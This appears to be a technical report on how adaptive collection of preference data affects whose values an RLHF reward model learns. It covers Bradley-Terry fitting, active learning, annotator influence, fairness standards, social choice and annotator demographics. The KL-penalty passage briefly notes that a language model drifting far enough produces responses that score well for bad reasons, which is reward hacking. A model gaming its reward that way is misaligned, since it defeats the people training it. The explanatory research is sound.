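# Whose values a reward model learns when preference data is collected adaptively

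## How people's choices become a reward model, and where selection enters

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses two at a time, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. The developer then uses the reward model's scores in place of people's judgments to train a language model on far more responses than anyone could read.

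The people who make the comparisons are few compared with the people who will use the assistant, and they disagree with one another, so the scores depend on whom the developer asks. Less obviously, the scores also depend on what the developer asks about. If annotators compare only arithmetic answers, their views on religion don't affect the scores. An algorithm can take over part of both decisions by sending out next whatever question the current reward model handles worst. Developers do this to save money, and the experiments that report savings mostly do not measure how it affects the mix of values in the finished scores.

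### From a comparison to a score

A preference comparison records a person's choice between responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred the longer answer. Training uses only the prompt, the two responses and the choice, with no record of whether the person chose that answer for its accuracy, caution or length.

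Labelling interfaces often offer more than two options. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work, that does not allow ties. Anthropic still reduced each answer to a choice between two responses before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response may not be correct, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative shown.

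To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r$ for the score. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means about 73 people in 100 choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means about 95 do. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions.

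The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs one number. Its parameters, $\theta$, start out knowing nothing about the scores, and the developer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. With $n$ comparisons, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

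In practice developers minimise $-\log L(\theta)$, which is equivalent to maximising $L(\theta)$. Each comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the change is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so a choice predicted at 0.98 hardly changes the scores, while an unlikely one changes them a lot.

The scores then steer the language model. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, in which $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the version from before this stage and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts:

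$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second penalises drift from the earlier version, with strength $\tau$. The penalty is needed because a model that drifts far enough will produce responses that score well for bad reasons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

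### The active learning loop

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks. According to the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, choosing comparisons well could cut annotation costs by 80%.

The plain way to spend the budget is random sampling. Every comparison in the pool then has the same selection probability, meaning the same chance of going out for labelling, and the labelled set resembles the pool apart from luck. Active learning lets the current model decide instead:

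1. Fit a reward model to the labels collected so far.
2. Score the unlabelled pool with an acquisition rule, a formula that ranks items by how useful a label from them would be.
3. Query people about the items at the top of the ranking.
4. Refit the reward model with the new labels, and go back to step 2.

When preference data is collected adaptively, the reward model fitted to early labels influences which questions are asked next, so selection probabilities depend on earlier annotators' answers. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems instead collect their preference data once, from fixed language models, and train on that.

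The case for the loop is that some comparisons are more informative than others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from this premise and reports steady gains over earlier selection methods. The largest claimed reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that their system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Not all of that tenfold gain comes from choosing better comparisons, since their system also updated the language model continuously and the conventional one gathered all its data up front.

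*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied only how pairs were chosen. It measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, and treated differences under 0.02 as noise. Choosing pairs at random raised the starting score by 0.278. Two rules introduced in the paper, which look for pairs with a large gap in quality, raised it by 0.312 and 0.339. Choosing the most uncertain pair raised it by 0.297, which is within noise of random. Two other established rules did clearly worse than random, at 0.224 and 0.230.

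Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, are more sceptical still. Using DPO on language models of up to seven billion parameters, they found no consistent advantage for uncertainty-based selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They tried only one selection rule, however, and it protected their most fragile model from occasional collapse. I read the evidence as showing that some active learning rules save labels in some set-ups.

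In all three experiments, a machine made the choices. Asghari and colleagues simulated every annotator with a single reward model, and the other two teams used AI judges. One judge has one set of preferences, so these experiments can show how fast a method recovers that set, but not whose preferences it favours when annotators disagree.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many acquisition rules rank items by how uncertain the model's predictions are, and this uncertainty can be of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more labels would remove. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure it, traces it to limited human feedback. Developers usually measure it with an ensemble, training several versions of the reward model from different random starting points and checking how far their scores diverge. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how many labels the developer collects,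 given the information available to the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) identifies it with variation among human annotators.

An ensemble can give a pair even odds on average for different reasons. If half the versions put the chance that people prefer the first response at 0.1 and half put it at 0.9, more labels will resolve the disagreement. If every version puts it at 0.5 after a thousand labels, people are split, and one more label will barely change the model.

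Whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal depends on what the model can observe. Suppose half the annotators always choose the blunt answer and half always choose the cautious one. A model given the annotators' names can predict every choice, while a model without them can do no better than chance, however much data it is given.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give the two responses in a pair scores about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's label. A rule that selects pairs by the model's confidence may therefore skip pairs that people disagree on.

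### Four places to select

The developer first selects prompts, and topics missing from those prompts yield no comparisons. Models then generate candidate responses, and annotators can choose only among these. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 language models to get varied responses. Next, the developer picks which pair of responses to show. Asghari and colleagues generated sixteen responses per prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and sent out one pair for comparison. The choice of pairs can affect the fitted scores as well as the cost of labeling. Finally, someone from the annotator pool, the people available to give labels, chooses between the two responses.

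Liu and colleagues write the last two choices as a single problem. If $q$ is a comparison, $j$ an annotator and $A_t$ the acquisition rule after $t$ rounds, the next query is

$$(q_{t+1},j_{t+1})=\arg\max_{(q,j)}A_t(q,j).$$

The usual choices for $A_t$ measure how much the developer would learn about the reward from a label. None of them refers to the target population, the people whose values the reward model should represent.

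### Share and influence

It is tempting to check representation by counting labels. A better quantity is influence: how far the fitted reward would change if a group's labels changed, for instance if the developer dropped them or replaced them with labels from everybody else. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply a standard formula for the effect of giving one comparison $d_i$ slightly more weight:

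$$\mathcal{I}(d_i)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d_i;\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss $\ell$ measures how that label pulls on the parameters, and $H$, the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset, limits how far they move. Adding up the influence of each of a group's labels gives a first approximation to the group's influence.

A small example shows how much a group's influence can differ from its share of the labels. Suppose there are 1,000 labels on two comparisons, each with its own score gap. The first is between a correct answer and gibberish, and 98% of people choose the correct answer. The second is between a blunt answer and a cautious one, and group A chooses the blunt answer 80% of the time while group B chooses it 20% of the time. For each comparison, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds among its labels.

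| | Group B's labels | Group B's share | Blunt-over-cautious gap | Same gap without group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 300, all on correct against gibberish | 30% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Case 2 | 100, all on blunt against cautious | 10% | 0.85 | 1.39 |

In both cases, group A gives 500 labels on the contested comparison and the rest on the easy one. In case 1, dropping group B leaves the gap on the easy comparison unchanged too, at 3.89, because group A's labels there have the same odds. Group B therefore had no influence in case 1, although it supplied almost a third of the data. In case 2, it supplied a tenth of the data and cut the contested gap by nearly 40%.

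A real reward model, however, shares parameters across prompts, so labels on easy comparisons would slightly affect its rewards for other prompts. The answer also depends on how one imagines the labels changing. If group B had reversed its labels in case 1, the model would have ended up preferring gibberish. That shows the effect of sabotage, but the relevant test of representation is to drop or replace the labels.

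According to the Stanford slides, easy comparisons count for so little because the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one outcome. It is 0.25 at even odds, 0.16 at 80% and 0.02 at 98%. An acquisition rule based on this quantity quickly shifts to contested comparisons, which increases the influence of whoever labels them. Whether those labelers include group B depends on how the developer selects annotators.

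### Pooled and annotator-aware models

The gap of 0.85 in case 2 comes from a pooled reward model, which ignores who gave each label. It corresponds to a person who picks the blunt answer seven times in ten, but nobody in the example does that. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

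The pooled figure also depends on how many labels each group gave. If the two groups were equally large in the target population, an average that represented that population would be even odds, a gap of zero. With 500 labels from group A and 100 from group B, the model instead learns a gap of 0.85.

An annotator-aware reward model takes the annotator's identity or group as an input. Fitted to the same 600 labels, it would give a gap of 1.39 for group A and −1.39 for group B, whatever share of the labels came from each group. Group B's estimate is still less precise because it has fewer labels, with a standard error of about 0.25 against 0.11 for group A, but it is no longer pulled toward group A's preferences.

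*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sorts existing methods by whether they fit one score for everyone, one per group or one per person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) shows how the personal kind can work without a separate model for each annotator. It fits $K$ shared reward functions $V_1,\dots,V_K$ and gives annotator $n$ a set of non-negative weights that sum to one:

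$$r_n(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{nk}\,V_k(x,y).$$

Because the weights differ, two annotators can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

Some methods that use identity cannot do this. Raj keeps the pooled model and fits a slope and an offset to each person's use of a 0–100 rating scale, pulling both towards the average when that person has given few ratings. Across 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3. Accuracy at predicting which of two responses people preferred stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a scale does not reorder the responses on it. The rationality parameter, which is fitted to each annotator and measures how reliably their choices follow the shared reward, has a similar limit. An annotator with a different but perfectly consistent view is modelled as an unreliable judge of everyone else's view.

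Even with a fully annotator-aware model, a developer who wants to train a single assistant for everybody must choose how to weight the separate scores when combining them. In a pooled model, the label counts already determine those weights.

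## Decide whose values the data should represent

Whether the weights set by label counts are biased depends on the target population and the standard of fairness, neither of which we can determine from the labels. If nurses gave half the labels, the data may suit a hospital's internal assistant but badly skew a public chatbot. People who agree on the target population can still disagree about whether fairness means asking everyone equally often or serving everyone equally well.

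The mathematics leaves the same gap. In their survey, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity that preference data should estimate as

$$P_x(y\succ y')=\Pr_{i\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\,y\succ_i y'\,\big],$$

the chance that a person $i$, drawn at random from the target population $\mathcal{A}$, prefers $y$ to $y'$ on prompt $x$. A different $\mathcal{A}$ gives a different right answer, so nobody can call an estimate too high or too low before naming $\mathcal{A}$.

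*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone the system will affect, whom it calls the stakeholder population. Since no developer can ask them all, the paper proposes choosing a subset whose feedback would produce roughly the same alignment as feedback from everyone. This is more demanding than matching the population's demographics, because two samples with the same demographics can produce different systems. The proposal also assumes that the labels are meant to represent people, which often isn't the case.

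### Extension, Evidence and Authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of what annotators contribute.

Under **Extension**, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to label. If the designers think a label is wrong, they have no reason to keep it. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project fits this account. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotator applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement.

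Under **Evidence**, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category because the crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and Anthropic did not filter the workers by agreement.

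Under **Authority**, designers have a reason to act on a label because of who the annotators are. A lone crowdworker lacks this authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to defer to them. The group can then settle a dispute without having found the correct answer, as a legislature can.

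The accounts lead to different pipelines:

| Account | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly noise | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of the finding | The percentage on each side |
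| Authority | A random, representative sample | A conflict that needs a fair rule | Whatever that rule yields, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

Coyne recommends choosing an account for each kind of question and running separate pipelines. Extension can apply to questions of tone, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Authority applies to whether the assistant should take a side in a political controversy. An instruction to pick the more "helpful" answer mixes several of these questions, so annotators have to guess which one the developer means.

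It is incoherent for a developer to remove annotators who disagree with its staff and then present the result as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this would let a company appear to hand over responsibility for harmful outputs while keeping nearly all control.

### When to ask reliable people more often

Under Extension, a reliable annotator is one who agrees with the designers, and a developer can send that person as many questions as they will answer. The same goes for Evidence about facts, except that reliability means knowledge, so a pharmacist should get more of the dosage questions than a random adult. Harm is a partial exception, even if one treats it as a matter of fact, because people outside a group may miss ways a response would hurt its members. Coyne concludes that the pool for questions about harm needs a wide range of people, though not necessarily in proportion to the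 size of their groups.

A developer that wants evidence about community views can either recruit people who predict others' views well or sample the community itself. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Beyond the Binary*, asking three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. Such annotators needn't resemble the community, but somebody should check their guesses against a real poll. If the developer samples the community instead, unequal selection probabilities do little damage as long as it records and corrects for them, as pollsters do. For example, each label from a group that is four times as likely to receive a question gets a quarter of the weight.

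Only the authority account requires the same kind of justification for unequal selection as for unequal votes. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has a condition called anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Weighted voting violates this condition. Conitzer and colleagues mention possible reasons for weighting evaluators differently in AI training, such as some having more experience or merely echoing others, and they leave open whether democratic norms apply at all. If those norms do apply, the fact that someone's label was more informative is a weak reason, because it shows only a benefit to the developer, and people who were asked fewer questions could reasonably want to know how they benefit.

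Selecting annotators for reliability can also change whose values the data represent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Even so, favouring consistent annotators would make a reward model trained on these ratings stricter. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer who checked only the pool's demographics would miss the shift.

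Effort is also an unreliable guide to whom a system should query. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of lecture slides, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from conference reviewers. A professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoc working 60-hour weeks writes 400 words. If the system sends the professor more queries because it treats long reviews as a sign of expertise, it is partly selecting for free time.

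### Four standards and one case

Four standards of fair treatment recur in this literature, usually one at a time.

- **Equal chance of being asked.** Every member of the target population has the same selection probability. This is a standard for the procedure, whatever its results.
- **Influence in proportion to population.** A group that makes up a fifth of the population should have a fifth of the influence on the result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a version for the finished language model, with a setting that trades proportionality against choosing the response that beats every other by majority vote.
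- **Equal accuracy.** The reward model should predict each group's choices equally well. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), the requirement is that the chance of ranking two responses correctly should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity.
- **Priority to the worst represented.** The developer should do most for the group that the system currently serves worst. A method called MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model for each group and then optimises for whichever group receives the lowest reward.

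Prioritizing the worst-represented group is hard when that group is also small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly in this case. Its alternative learns what the groups' annotations have in common instead of fitting each group separately, and it improved win rates by up to 20%. *APPA* (2026) is milder. It gives extra weight to groups with low past rewards and returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are close.

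Suppose a population of 10,000 has 8,000 people in a majority group and 2,000 in a minority group. The developer collects 1,000 labels, one per person, half from each group. Both groups label the same mix of comparisons, so each group's influence on a pooled reward model is roughly proportional to its label count. The finished model predicts the majority's choices with 75% accuracy and the minority's with 70%.

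| Standard | Majority | Minority | Who has a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being asked | 6.25% chance | 25% chance | Majority |
| Influence in proportion to population | 50% of influence, 80% of people | 50% of influence, 20% of people | Majority |
| Equal accuracy | 75% | 70% | Minority |
| Priority to the worst represented | 75% | 70% | Minority, if the developer could have raised its 70% |

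One critic can say that the data favour the minority while another says that the model fails the minority, without either being wrong about the facts.

The two complaints from the majority have different remedies. Suppose the developer multiplies each majority label by 1.6 and each minority label by 0.4. The majority then has 80% of the influence and the minority 20%, as proportionality requires, but each majority member still had only a quarter of a minority member's chance of being asked. If the groups disagree, the new weights will probably lower the model's accuracy for the minority.

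It is also possible to resolve one of the minority's two complaints without resolving the other. A developer could equalize accuracy by lowering the majority's from 75% to 70%, which would do nothing for the minority. Raising accuracy to 85% for the majority and 72% for the minority would serve the minority better, even though the gap would widen from 5 points to 13.

Asking everyone with equal probability wouldn't resolve the conflict either, because the minority's preferences would be estimated less precisely. About 800 labels would come from the majority and 200 from the minority, so estimates of the minority's preferences would have about twice the standard error of the majority's.

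A reward model may also be less accurate for a minority because its members disagree with each other. If 70% of them choose one response and 30% choose the other on each comparison, a model with no other information about them can't predict their choices with more than 70% accuracy. The gap in accuracy would then reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and a developer could close it only by learning more about individuals or making the model worse for the majority. Developers should therefore estimate the highest accuracy achievable for each group before treating a gap as an injustice.

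The three accounts help in choosing among the standards. Under Authority, an equal chance of being asked and proportional influence both matter, because the annotators' standing comes from representing the population. When annotators provide Evidence about community views, their influence must be proportional, but their chances of being asked need not be equal. Neither is required under Extension or when annotators provide Evidence about facts. The two accuracy-based standards can apply under any of the accounts because they concern what users receive.

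### The argument from efficiency

Targeting labels purely for information might benefit everyone, which is the best argument for it. If Google DeepMind's tenfold reduction in comparisons held with real annotators, a developer could spend the savings on groups it currently leaves out. Suppose random sampling gives the two groups accuracies of 75% and 70%, while targeted sampling gives 80% and 74% for the same money. Objecting to the unequal selection would then mean asking both groups to accept a worse reward model. That objection has little force under Evidence, but it still has some under Authority, because people may want a say even in decisions that others would make well for them.

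But targeting could equally give 80% for the majority and 66% for the minority. The population average would still rise from 74% to 77.2%, so a developer who tracked only the average would count this as a success and miss the minority's four-point loss.

The Stanford slides add a feedback loop. Groups that get good help use the system more and supply more data, which makes the next version better for them. In the slides' simple model, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. This illustrative figure depends on superlinear returns, where doubling a group's data more than doubles the quality it receives. With diminishing returns, the same model closes the gap. For example, if quality grows with the square root of the data, a 10% advantage falls to about 5% in one round. Developers have to measure quality for each group to find out whether a real system widens or narrows such gaps.

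Efficiency and fairness can improve together, so the slides' claim that nobody can optimise both at once is too strong as a general rule. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared a standard pooled method with one that keeps groups' preferences separate while learning the reward. Keeping them separate raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. They used a controlled setting without noise, so the result shows only that joint improvement is possible.

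Where the two do conflict, the slides suggest a workable compromise. The developer sets a floor $\tau$ for every group and optimises freely above it:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\text{Utility}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{g}\,\text{Quality}_g(\theta)\ge\tau.$$

To represent each group in the data, a developer can collect a minimum number of labels from each one and use active learning within it. Other methods divide the label budget using a welfare objective that accounts for groups. Either way, the developer has to specify how much average quality it will give up.

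### Social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly how to combine conflicting judgments, using the tools of social choice theory. They point out that fitting one reward model to people who disagree already combines their preferences, only opaquely. The choice of method can decide the outcome, as in their example of 23 voters who rank three alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking |
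|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three reasonable voting rules give three different winners from the same people's rankings. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked-pairs method breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

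A developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model has in effect already chosen one of these rules. Halpern and colleagues show that the model ranks responses by their Borda scores when it has unlimited data and each response's score can vary freely.

Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing explicitly whose values count. In one design, several people rank each set of responses, and a stated voting rule combines their rankings before training. In another, the developer trains an annotator-aware model, describes to it a set of people who mirror the stakeholder population, and combines the ratings it predicts for them. Because this set is chosen separately from the people who gave labels, asking a group more often doesn't give it more votes. However, the second design needs good predictions for groups with few labels, so the problem of unequal accuracy returns. To choose the people, Conitzer and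 colleagues suggest borrowing random selection methods from citizens' assemblies or letting stakeholders elect representatives. The random selection methods can also inform how existing data is weighted.

A developer also has to choose a standard before collecting data, because some standards need information that some data lacks. Halpern and colleagues describe one response that gives everyone a utility of 2 and another that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. If each annotator makes one anonymous comparison, the results split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, so the developer cannot tell from the data that the second response divides people. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the different types of annotator. A developer who saved money by collecting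 only one comparison from each annotator may therefore be unable to adopt an egalitarian standard later.

### The objection to preferences

This report has so far treated preferences as the basis for learning values, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think is a mistake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a choice alone reveals neither. Sometimes people have no preference between two options. For example, a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, but a reward model still has to give each a score.

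They also argue that adding up annotators' answers doesn't necessarily identify what is good. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, that doesn't show that the model should write them, and there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto. In their view, an assistant should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on. Preferences would serve as information about those norms. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had earlier distinguished revealed preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment, and described the main task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

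Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some labels express any preference at all. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical answer, and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 an opinion formed on the spot. They picked those cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. But the cases suggest that not every disagreement in a dataset is about values.

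Padmakumar and colleagues answer the general objection on practical grounds. They argue that choosing between two responses is far easier than writing an ideal one, that training on such choices works surprisingly well, and that companies will probably keep doing it. These are good reasons to keep improving preference data, but they don't answer the philosophical point. Padmakumar and colleagues also concede that their own method, which gives everyone equal weight, does not settle how to represent minorities fairly.

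A developer who accepts that point still has to choose annotators, because someone must judge whether a response meets the agreed norm, and people disagree about what "harmful" covers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest choosing annotators from among those a harm would affect most directly, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The first option departs from an equal chance of being asked and the second from proportional influence, but a developer could give everyone else a reason for either.

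## Recruit the annotators and find out how they differ

An acquisition rule can choose only among people in the annotator pool. If nobody in the pool is over 70, reweighting can't correct for that later because there are no labels from people over 70 to reweight. Before any algorithm runs, recruitment has therefore already limited whose values the reward model can learn. The developer also needs a way to tell annotators apart. Demographic traits are the usual choice, but they work much better for some purposes than for others.

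### Who is in the pool

Crowd workers do short paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) reports that these workers are mainly young, and that women are the majority in the United States but scarce in most other countries. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited on Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and found that its workers outside the UK and the US come mostly from Europe and North America. They ran 33 separate country studies with quotas so that the most active workforces wouldn't fill the sample. Their participants came from 75 countries but were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

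Companies also use contractors and in-house experts, and the two groups can disagree sharply. In DICES, a dataset led by Google researchers, safety experts and a diverse panel of paid contractors judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The expert label differed from the contractors' majority on 34% of them (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A reward model trained on the experts' labels would be far stricter than one trained on the contractors' majority labels.

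Volunteers can include people the paid platforms miss. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed labels from one project whose volunteers came from 87 countries. But volunteers decide for themselves whether to take part, so those from a given country may not resemble its population.

Public comparison sites get their labels from users. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put their own questions to two language models and vote for the better answer. Kirk and colleagues describe these sites' users as narrow communities that lean towards coding and other practical tasks, and the published votes don't include voters' demographics. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse with PRISM's participants than with LMArena's voters, though the two groups also asked about different things.

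### What three annotator studies found

**PRISM.** In late 2023, PRISM's 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participants included samples of at least 300 people each from the UK and the US, roughly matched to the census.

Background affected what people asked about. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, religion and region predicted which of 22 topics a person raised, and 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But the groups' questions overlapped a great deal. In 84% of clusters of very similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as diverse as a random draw would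 have been.

Background also affected which models people liked. Llama-7B fell seven places in the rankings among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. These are among the largest moves, and rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, so chance may explain part of these moves in small regional groups.

In the experiment most useful to a developer, small panels picked a model for everyone. Panels of 100 American men picked models that suited the full US sample less well than those picked by representative panels. Panels of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the full sample as well or better, but left non-White participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel. People also disagreed widely within a single country. In the US sample, even the most popular of four models was people's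 first choice at most 45% of the time.

For the **DICES** dataset, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 US contractors and dropped 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most datasets have three to five raters per item. Because everyone rated the same conversations, differences between groups' ratings can't come from differences in what they saw.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a conversation in which a user tells a chatbot they are off to look for "the lynching tree", and it replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence in the United States explains the gap. This is plausible, but with groups this small, a handful of the 350 conversations could show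 a gap as wide by chance.

Across all the conversations, the groups look much less distinct. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. Alpha ranged from 0.145 to 0.215 among raters of the same race or ethnicity, and from 0.159 to 0.189 between each group and everyone else. Sharing a race or ethnicity is therefore a poor predictor of whether two raters will agree on a conversation.

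Grouping raters by both race and gender showed that White men agreed with each other at 0.218 and White women at only 0.114, so the figure of 0.145 for White raters as a whole is not accurate for either group. White men also chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people matched to the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. Compared with Asian participants, Black participants averaged 0.18 points higher and Hispanic participants averaged 0.41 points lower on the same comments, with other traits held constant. People aged 60 to 64 averaged 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly.

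Most of the variation lay within these groups. In Hu and Collier's analysis of the same ratings, all demographic traits together explained 2.9% of the variation. Differences between the comments explained another 29%, leaving about two-thirds for individual differences and noise. For politeness ratings of emails, demographics explained 1.4%.

Pei and Jurgens also tried to infer who had labelled an older dataset containing the same comments. White participants' average ratings correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian participants at about 0.4, which Pei and Jurgens took as a sign that the original annotators were mostly White. I don't think this inference is safe, because each comment had only about nine ratings, perhaps six from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it would tend to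 correlate better with the old scores whoever the original annotators were. Recording annotators' backgrounds at the start is much easier than inferring them later.

### Are demographics a usable guide?

A trait that explains 3% or 4% of the variation sounds negligible, and for predicting one person's answer it nearly is. But a reward model averages over thousands of answers. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B choose a blunt response over a cautious one, and that the groups are equally large. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in choices:

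$$\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}}=\frac{0.1^2}{0.5\times0.5}=0.04.$$

But a reward model fitted only to group A scores the blunt response 0.41 higher, and one fitted only to group B scores it 0.41 lower. More labels from the same pool would only make the estimate more precise.

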